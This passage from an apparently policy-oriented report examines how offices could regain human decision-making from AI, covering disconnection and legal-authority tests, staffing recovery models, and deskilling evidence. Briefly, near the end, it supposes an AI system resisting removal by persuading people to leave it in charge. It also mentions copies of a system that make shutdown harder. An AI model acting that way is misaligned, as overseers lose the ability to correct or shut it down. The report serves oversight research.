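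A single threshold for a country probably cannot be measured. By Sahoo's definition, it depends on how fast AI improves and how deeply institutions have delegated, so an office could cross it without losing any employees, just because AI became cheaper. An office can estimate how long rebuilding would take and what it would cost, and its owners can say in advance how much they would pay. Some of Sahoo's suggested indicators would help with these estimates, such as how long policy experts stay in their jobs and whether institutions can coordinate without AI. The gap between human and AI decision times is less useful because it widens whenever AI gets faster, even if people have lost no ability.

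Even a purely competitive institution may have reason to pay to keep some human capacity in reserve. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that if damaging AI incidents become common, firms and countries that recover well could overtake those that adopted AI first. The argument rests on hypothetical scenarios.

The model in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) assumes that people learn faster the more of a skill they still have. A small term, ε, represents what they could relearn from almost nothing through education or training. The paper calls full dependence practically irreversible when ε is small. Yet in its sensitivity test, recovery still occurred when ε was cut from 0.25 to 0.01, but took about 78 time units instead of 28. If people stop delegating the task, recovery starts slowly and then speeds up. Park and colleagues describe their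 threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model. In both models, recovery depends heavily on whether an institution would stop using AI for as long as it takes people to relearn the work.

### Six requirements

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and deliberative infrastructure (forums for debate). These would be of little use to officials who had no right to intervene, could not see the files or could not turn the system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes similar factors among the things that make intervention possible. Each of the six requirements has a test that an outsider could observe.

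| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Enough staff decide a sample of past cases correctly without AI, at the speed the service needs |
| Institutional knowledge | Staff new to the task resolve unusual cases using only the office's own records and colleagues |
| Deliberative infrastructure | The responsible body sets an agenda, hears objections and reaches a decision without AI-written papers |
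| Legal authority | Named officials can suspend the system without the consent of its supplier or of any AI member |
| Access to information | Staff retrieve everything they need for a case while the system is off |
| Ability to disconnect | Engineers stop the system and every copy of it, and the services that depend on it keep running |

The six scores should not be averaged, because an office that fails one test cannot make up for it with the other five.

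An office that takes decisions back from an AI system will often do so because the system has gone wrong, so the sample of past cases should include plenty that the system decided badly. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two groups with different learning histories are both 68% accurate without AI, but one would catch more of the AI system's failures than the other.

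Institutional knowledge is easy to overlook because much of it is unwritten. A benefits officer may know that one employer's payslips are unreliable, or why the office stopped accepting a certain form. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect human abilities to return on their own once they remove an AI system, but may find that skilled staff are scarce, unwritten knowledge has gone and people no longer trust human decisions. This distrust could undermine an otherwise successful recovery if officials secretly consult the old system or applicants demand its verdict.

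The legal test for a mixed board is whether its human members can meet the quota by themselves. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) distinguishes the option to take back control from the capacity to do so. It proposes that responsibility should pass to people only after they have demonstrated that capacity. Until then, developers and deployers would share it.

Disconnecting an AI system can take more than turning off one switch, because several copies may be running and other software may continue to act on their past outputs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extra copies can keep a service running during a shutdown but can also make a harmful process harder to stop. The fallback also has to work without the AI system. For example, if a paper archive's search tool uses the same model as the claims system, turning off the model forces staff to search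 the archive by hand.

### Recovery time and tolerable delay

An office passes the overall test if recovery takes less time than the service can acceptably remain degraded. Steps that can run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. For example, a benefits office might need two days to authorise a takeover, one day to disconnect the system, three weeks to export its records and three years to train enough staff. If it does all of these at the same time, recovery takes three years, even if engineers finish the technical steps sooner.

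The tolerable delay varies just as much. It may be hours for a payment network and months for a planning department. An office can sometimes extend it, for instance by paying every claimant last month's amount while new claims wait. This could be far cheaper than keeping a full staff in reserve, but it doesn't help first-time claimants.

Staffing deserves the most attention because it takes the longest to repair. Suppose the benefits office has 100 qualified staff when it hands its decisions to AI, and would need 60 to resume making those decisions itself. It stops recruiting, and 10% of the remaining staff leave each year. When the office rebuilds, each qualified person can train one newcomer every three years, and newcomers can train others as soon as they qualify.

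| Years without recruits | Qualified staff left | Years to return to 60 if nobody leaves | Years to return to 60 if 10% still leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 15 |

If nobody leaves during the rebuilding, the number of staff doubles every three years, from 12 to 24, then 48, then 96. If 10% of both staff and trainees leave each year, the number grows by only about 46% every three years.

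These figures are also optimistic because they assume that enough people apply, that all of them qualify, and that staff who have not decided a claim for years are still good at it. They do not account for the cases that trainers cannot handle while teaching. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that AI agents are likely to take over the tasks through which junior staff learn, so the office might have to reserve some simple claims for trainees.

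If nobody leaves during the rebuilding, recovery takes three years whether 59 people remain or 30. A manager who monitored only the recovery time would see no change from the fifth year to the eleventh. In the twelfth year the staff falls below 30, and the recovery time doubles to six years. But if claimants can wait no longer than a few weeks, the office already fails the test in the fifth year, when the staff drops below 60. The office could prevent this by letting the staff shrink to 60 and then qualifying six people a year to replace those who leave. Training takes three years, so the office would need about 18 trainees at any time.

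### Plans, exercises and drills

A written recovery plan is easy to produce but is weak evidence that people could resume making the decisions. An auditor can check it against the payroll and may find that four of the ten people it names have left. But the auditor can't tell from the payroll whether the other six could still decide a claim.

In a tabletop exercise, the responsible people talk through an imagined failure. This is good at exposing confusion about authority, such as when two managers each think that only the other can suspend the system. But participants can say that staff would process the claims by hand without anyone having to decide one, so the exercise doesn't test whether staff could do it.

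Only a live drill, in which staff do real work without the AI system, tests all the parts together. It has to last long enough for problems to build up. Suppose the office receives 600 claims a day and its staff can decide 500 without AI. A one-day drill would look like a success, because it would leave only 100 claims waiting and some overtime would clear them. After 20 working days, 2,000 claims would be waiting, which is four full days of work for the staff.

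The organisers of a drill must also turn off AI that nobody regards as part of the decision, such as software that summarises files or translates letters. Some drills should be unannounced, because a manager with a month's notice can ask retired staff to come back for the day.

Claimants are harmed if people make more mistakes than the system would have. The office can reduce this risk by first having staff decide claims without seeing the system's answers, while the system's decisions still take effect. This tests their skill safely, but not whether records and connected services work when the system is off. A live drill in one district, with quick appeals, could test that next. For decisions that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon, a realistic simulator is better than a live drill.

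An occasional drill won't keep people skilled. Park and colleagues simulated people working with highly capable AI. Those who had to do a fifth of their tasks without it kept a capability of only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though that was nearly twice the 0.16 kept by those with no such rule. The model's threshold is unproven, so the exact figures may not hold, but the result suggests that an office needs regular practice as well as an annual test.

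### A model from financial law

Financial firms in the EU already have to show that they could manage without an important technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) (European Union, 2022), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other firms to prepare exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a contract without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another provider or bring it in-house. The exit plan for each contract must be realistic and feasible, with a schedule that fits the contract's terms, according to Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, an unofficial copy of the detailed rules.

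DORA also requires something close to the overall test. Firms must set a recovery time objective for each function, and most must test their continuity plans at least once a year. Under the technical standards, clearing houses and securities depositories must restore critical functions within two hours. The tests must challenge the assumptions behind the plan, check that staff can respond, and show that critical functions can run on backup systems "for a sufficient period of time". Firms must also consider a scenario in which they lose a critical number of staff.

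Larger or riskier firms that regulators select must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. Lawmakers accepted some risk to working banks in return for a realistic test, which is a useful precedent for live drills. However, these tests examine defences against hackers and do not require anyone to do the work without AI.

DORA would not guarantee a return to human decisions. A bank whose AI system approves loans could satisfy the exit rules by switching to another AI supplier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires firms to keep the skills they need to oversee their suppliers, but staff with those skills may be unable to assess a loan. The exit rules also concern services from other companies, including those in the same group, so they would not cover a system that the bank built and runs itself. A rule for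 high-stakes decisions could borrow DORA's deadlines and tests and also require at least one tested exit that returns decisions to people.

The benefits office could also require a transition period in its contract with the supplier. Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) reproduces a recital under which contracts should provide for mandatory transition periods, during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere. A year of guaranteed service would lengthen the office's tolerable delay considerably if the supplier were closing down, but it would not help if the office had to stop the system because its decisions were dangerous.

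Two hours is too short to train anyone, and no group of clerks could settle a modern clearing house's trades by hand. Conventional software could instead apply rules that people wrote and understand, while staff decide the exceptions. An office that can do this has restored human decision-making, even though machines still do most of the calculating.

### Whether people need the old skills

Preserving the old skills may be a mistake. Few people think a bank should be able to keep its ledgers by hand, and a minister can run a health service without being able to perform surgery. On this view, people instead need to be able to set goals for AI systems, recognise bad results and replace a system that fails. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* notes that delegating more can be worthwhile if it frees people to acquire more valuable expertise. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition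 in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who lose technical skills might develop better judgment instead, though it offers no sure way to stop people from always delegating the same skill first.

The argument for relying on a second AI system is convincing when the problem lies in a single system. If a supplier goes bankrupt, a second system might restore the service within days, and training 60 people instead would be wasteful. A second system doesn't help if a court rules that people must make the decision. It also doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is possible when both learned from similar data. An office that relies on a second system should therefore check how often the two fail on the same cases.

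Directing an AI system also takes some knowledge of the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people could end up able to delegate a task but unable to judge the outcome accurately. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) lists the capacities people would still need, including setting goals, contesting decisions and refusing automation. It pairs refusal with the ability to rebuild a practice, arguing that refusing achieves little if people can do nothing afterwards. An office might not need 60 people who can decide claims, but it would need enough to judge the system's work and teach others.

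Moving people to new skills may also work only for a while. Park and colleagues modelled workers who gave one skill to AI and spent all the time they saved on another. The workers' overall capability rose slightly, but both skills collapsed once AI became good at the second one too. The result assumes that people hand over whatever AI does better, which an employer could forbid. The worry is still reasonable, because AI can now do so many kinds of work.

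The most serious challenge to the staffing figures is that AI could teach people faster. If an AI tutor cut training from three years to one, but each newcomer still needed a human trainer, the office could return to 60 staff in one year if it had kept 35, or in three years if it had kept 12. If newcomers needed no human trainer, the office could start with no staff and be ready in a year, given enough recruits, so there would be much less reason to keep experienced staff in reserve.

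The office can test this before relying on it. It could have an AI tutor train ten recruits, then turn the tutor off and give the recruits the same cases as experienced staff. Until such a group passes, the office should plan on three years. The tutor must also be available and trustworthy when the office needs it, which is unlikely if the office has just shut down AI systems from the same supplier. Training materials written by people and a store of past cases checked by experts would provide a partial backup.

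An office could set one deadline for replacing a failed AI system with another and a separate deadline for returning its decisions to people. For benefit claims, the office might allow a week for the replacement and a year for the return to people, and make provisional payments in the meantime. No AI system should take over a decision to go to war, even briefly, so the people responsible have to be ready to make it at once.

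## Evidence on skills that were lost and rebuilt

The benefits office's staffing plan assumed that officials who had not decided a claim for years could still decide one. Whether that is reasonable depends on how quickly unused skills fade and how quickly they return. Few studies have tested this with AI, and most of them cover only minutes or months. Evidence on longer gaps comes from pilots, accountants, an aircraft factory, a nuclear weapons plant, and organisations that suddenly lost their computers.

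### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

In late 2021 four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The system was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

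The fall of 6 percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but a heavier workload might. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The rate also fell much more for the five women doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than for the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%), and the women account for about two thirds of the overall fall. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

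A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
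|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different growths. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker evidence because they were still learning. Their third phase came on average 17 months after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the third phase.

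The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the system is gone. A doctor who expects the system back tomorrow may simply look less carefully today. This matters for the benefits office because a lapse of attention might correct itself within weeks, but a loss of skill would need retraining. A study that followed the same doctors while they alternated between working with and without AI, and then after the AI was removed completely, would help distinguish the two.

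*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. There is also no known remedy, as Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* He expected deskilling to be a very active research topic over the next decade.

### People who learn with AI

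Restoring human decisions may also depend on newcomers, who have no old skill to recover. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. A random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, but it is closer to 15%. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a person needs to catch a machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin attribute this gap to the errors that people without AI ran into and had to fix themselves.

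How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the second group may have already been more interested in learning. The experiment lasted about an hour and measured what people failed to learn, not whether they lost skills they already had.

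*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, some participants had help from GPT-5 on twelve fraction problems and others did not, and then everyone worked on three more without it. People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who never had it. The AI users also skipped more problems.

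Part of that gap probably came from how participants were screened. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the last problems and those who had not solving 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some participants may have been unwilling to work on the last problems rather than unable to solve them.

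Longer studies have found similar results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version designed to support learning reduced the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

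AI can evidently help people learn when they use it to understand a task, but it can prevent learning when it does the task for them. An AI tutor for new officials should therefore explain claims rather than decide them.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and usually fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, and some lost track of their position without the map display, did not know what to do next on the route or failed to recognise a faulty instrument. Pilots who actively followed what the automation was doing seemed to keep these mental skills better.

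A larger study also found some loss of hand-flying skill. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than how long ago a pilot finished flight school. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still land the aircraft.

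Research on other tasks also suggests that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, with larger losses on cognitive tasks. Deciding a benefit claim is a cognitive task, so the pilots' retention of manual skills gives little reason to expect the office's staff to retain theirs.

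Lapsed skills can return much faster than people first learned them. In 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker retested people who had trained for weeks on a task similar to flying by instruments. Even after two years they had lost little, and they regained what they had lost within the first minutes of practice. Memorised facts are less durable. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much less time he needed to relearn lists of meaningless syllables than to learn them. This difference, which he called *savings*, was about a third of the original time after a day and about a fifth after a month.

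The benefits office could measure savings directly. Suppose five former officials return and reach the required standard in six months, while a newcomer needs three years. The savings are then 83% of the training time, and a list of former staff is nearly as useful as a reserve of current ones for any service that can wait six months. If the officials need two and a half years, the list is almost useless. The test would have to cover recent changes in the law, which former officials never learned.

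The usual way to protect a skill is to practise it. Pilots have to return to the simulator regularly, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that people in offices with AI also practise working without it. It argues that as a system improves, its human overseer gets fewer chances to do the work and so becomes worse at noticing errors.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

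The closest organisational case to withdrawing an AI system involves much older technology. For over a decade, a Finnish IT firm with almost 1,000 employees had used software that automated the accounts for its fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. In 2015 it replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked this automation. Its accountants then had to calculate how much value each asset had lost, typically in a spreadsheet.

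Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed employees of the firm and the supplier from November 2016. The firm had kept its accountants, but they had not stayed in practice during the automated years and had lost some of their expertise. Nobody had noticed the loss while the software worked. More than a year after the change, the accountants still thought mistakes were likely.

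The study is limited because only two of the people in the first round of interviews were directly involved in this kind of accounting, and nobody had tested their skills before the software was removed. Some of their difficulty may have come from the new system, which would have been awkward even for an expert. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes how skill loss can reinforce itself. People who rely on automation become complacent and pay less attention to how the work is done, so they depend on the automation even more. Workers and managers may not notice this happening, which is a good reason to run drills before anyone needs the skills.

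### Forgetting at Lockheed

Organisations can lose skills even when no machine takes over, because production slows and people leave. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied how much labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Manufacturers normally need less labour per aircraft as they gain experience. But Lockheed's deliveries fell from about 40 a year in the early 1970s to fewer than ten in 1978, and the labour needed per aircraft rose again.

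Benkard treats experience as a stock that grows with each aircraft and shrinks with time. With the rate of loss that Benkard estimated, it works roughly like this:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + aircraft built last month

Losing 4% of accumulated experience a month adds up to about 39% a year. If production is steady, the stock of experience settles at about 25 months' worth of output, because the monthly loss then equals the monthly gain. Halving production therefore eventually halves the stock. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per aircraft by 20%, a common figure in the industry, losing half the stock raises the labour needed per aircraft by 25%.

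At this rate, the benefits office would retain 61% of its experience after one year without claims and about 8% after five. Handling a few claims steadily would preserve a small, stable amount of experience. The comparison is rough because claims differ from aircraft, but it suggests that stopping completely is much worse than cutting back.

Other economists doubt that the passing of time was the main cause. According to the Minneapolis Fed, they compared production costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at the maker of the MD-80, another airliner. Costs rose slightly around each strike, then quickly returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers who knew how to build the aircraft had stayed while the workers were away. Lockheed's long slowdown was different because it broke up experienced teams. A strike is also much shorter than a slump, so the comparison cannot show that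 managers would have preserved the skill for five years. It does suggest that an office that can't afford to keep everyone should keep the supervisors and managers who know how to do the work.

Benkard also found that experience with the original TriStar only partly carried over to a later, shorter version. Officials who return to a task after an AI system has run it for years may have the same problem, because the rules, forms and records will have changed.

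### Fogbank

In the 2000s the United States needed to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles, but had forgotten how to make one of its materials, a classified substance code-named Fogbank. The government had produced Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Fox News quotes this explanation from a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

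Recovery was slow and expensive. Engineers developed a tentative process in March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The NNSA made the work a top priority that September and needed another year and $69 million to find a working method. The Navy received its first refurbished warhead seven months later.

Better records would not have solved everything, because the workers of the 1980s did not know that their process depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. They could not have written this down or told their successors. Modern purification removed the impurity, and the new batches failed. Los Alamos National Laboratory described the recovery in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, which Nuclear Watch New Mexico highlighted in *Curating the Stockpile*.

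People disagree about what the episode shows. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. The NNSA called the difficulties normal for a new and complex production process, though it agreed that retirements had made them worse. In the same statement, which the Center published, the NNSA said the new material was at least as good as the old. These accounts are all compatible with a slow recovery that succeeded because the government was willing to pay for it. The engineers also had a clear target, since a batch either passed the tests or failed, but an office that has forgotten how to judge difficult claims may not be able to tell when it has relearned.

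### Steering by the stars

Sailors can find their position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring midshipmen to learn this in the late 1990s, because satellite navigation was far more accurate and much easier. The Academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam the satellite signals or attack the ship's computers.

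This recovery took little effort. The academy began with about three hours of teaching. The method was in textbooks, the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, the Navy still had older officers who had learned it as midshipmen, and the government still published the tables that navigators need. Three hours is only an introduction, however, and does not show that a crew could cross an ocean without satellites.

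As with Fogbank, people had stopped using the skill for many years. But this skill was public and another institution still practised it, while the skill of making Fogbank was secret and belonged to a single plant. An office that hands over its decisions to AI could therefore protect itself by ensuring that people elsewhere, such as in a neighbouring region, still make similar ones. This would not work if every region bought the same AI system.

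### Back to manual work overnight

Cyberattacks have forced organisations to work without their computers at no notice, much as an unannounced drill would.

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. Technicians drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The hackers had also disabled some remote-control equipment, so the companies ran parts of the grid manually for months. They could do this because the switches still worked by hand and the technicians were used to operating them. Security experts warned that more automated grids in other countries might take longer to recover.

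Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, lost access to thousands of computers on 19 March 2019, when criminals encrypted its files and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay. It ran many of its plants manually, and the BBC reported that retired workers came back to help because they remembered how to do this. The worst-affected division was back to 70% to 80% of normal output in about a week, except for one unit that was almost at a standstill. Restoring all the computers took months, and the attack cost roughly $70 million. Hydro had backups of its data, and the manual work might have lasted much longer without them.

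The University of Vermont Medical Center had a harder time after a cyberattack in October 2020 left it without electronic patient records for nearly a month. Staff went back to paper records, which some younger employees had never used. The New York Times reported that the cancer centre could at first treat only about a quarter of its usual chemotherapy patients, and that nurses tried to reconstruct treatment plans from memory. The hospital put the cost at more than $50 million, much of it lost revenue.

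Patients can die in such a period. Hannah Neprash and colleagues studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals using data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. About three in 100 of these patients normally died in hospital, compared with about four in 100 of those already there when an attack began. The estimate rests on fairly few attacks, but it is a reason to set limits on a live drill in a hospital that a drill in a permit office does not need.

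None of these organisations had handed its main decisions to a machine. Doctors in Vermont still knew how to diagnose cancer, but they could not see patients' histories or treatment plans. The attacks are therefore good evidence on access to information and the ability to run equipment by hand, but much weaker evidence on whether people could go back to making judgments they no longer make.

### How far the cases apply to AI

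| Case | Time away from the task | What remained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accountants | About ten years | The staff, out of practice | Still worried about mistakes after a year |
| Fogbank | Almost 20 years | Few records, hardly any experienced staff | Over a year after the first failed process |
| Celestial navigation | Over a decade | Textbooks, tables and outside teachers | A few hours for the basics |
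| Ukrainian grid | Little or none | Manual switches and practised technicians | Hours for power, months for remote control |
| Norsk Hydro | Years in some plants | Retired workers and backups | About a week for most production |

Time away from a task does not predict recovery time well. Recovery time seems to depend more on what remained, especially people who had done the work and a way to check the result. Five cases that differ in so many other ways cannot establish this. They are also a biased sample, because people write about recoveries that succeeded or failed dramatically. A firm that tried to return to manual work and then quietly bought another system would leave little trace.

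Most of these cases were probably easier than taking work back from AI would be. Hydro's workers understood how to make aluminium, and the old method had once been good enough. An AI system may do work that people have never done, or have never done at that scale. The fund's directors, for example, have never read forty proposals a quarter, so they have no earlier skill to recover.

The emergencies were also short, and everyone expected them to end. People worked long hours, customers were patient, and specialists came from elsewhere to help. That goodwill would not last beyond the first few months of a permanent return to human decisions. An office also could not borrow staff from its neighbours if a fault in a widely used model had forced all of them to stop using AI on the same day.

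None of the cases involves a system that resisted removal. The closest is the attack in Ukraine, where intelligent opponents locked operators out and damaged the equipment they needed for recovery. Technicians regained control because they could reach switches that the hackers could not. This gives some support for keeping physical controls off any network. But the hackers did not try to persuade anyone to leave them in charge, whereas an AI system might, and by then it might have a good record to cite.

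AI could make recovery easier in one respect than it was in these cases. The engineers who remade Fogbank had to search through old papers and work out by experiment what their predecessors had done. An AI system that has decided claims for ten years may leave a complete record of its cases, and another AI system could help people study that record. The record would be less useful if the recorded reasons were not the ones that led to the decisions.

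### Judging together

All of this evidence concerns what individuals can do or what an organisation can produce, but a participation threshold is meant to protect decisions in which a board or a parliament has to weigh conflicting interests and agree on something its members will defend. Nobody seems to have tested whether a group that relied on AI for years deliberates worse once the AI is gone. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents changed how groups described a shape, had no stage without the agents.

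Related research suggests that groups hold knowledge that their members do not have separately. In 1995 Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote trained people to assemble radios, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, people who worked with the group they had trained in remembered more and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. They had learned who was good at what. In later experiments, the advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed the groups. A board could therefore lose some of its ability through turnover even if every new director was as skilled as the old one. The comparison is limited, though, because deciding whether to close a hospital has no correct result, unlike assembling a radio.

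Japan is a rare example of a country that restored a form of collective judgment after a long gap. It suspended jury trials in 1943 and passed a law in 2004 to bring ordinary citizens back into serious criminal trials. The new system started in 2009, after preparation that included many mock trials. By then, hardly anyone could have had experience of the old juries. Six citizens now sit with three professional judges, and a guilty verdict needs a majority that includes at least one citizen and at least one judge.

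That sets a minimum level of participation for both judges and citizens. Only the minimum for judges has a practical effect, because without it the six citizens could convict by themselves. A majority takes five votes and there are only three judges, so at least two citizens must always agree even without a rule requiring it.

The Japanese case is encouraging because it shows that citizens can take part in grave decisions after 66 years without practice. It is less clear that they decide independently. The great majority of trials still ended in conviction, which could mean that prosecutors bring only strong cases or that citizens follow the judges. Japan also had human judges who had kept deciding cases throughout those years and could explain the law to the citizens. If an AI system had replaced those judges, the citizens would have had to rely on it for explanations.
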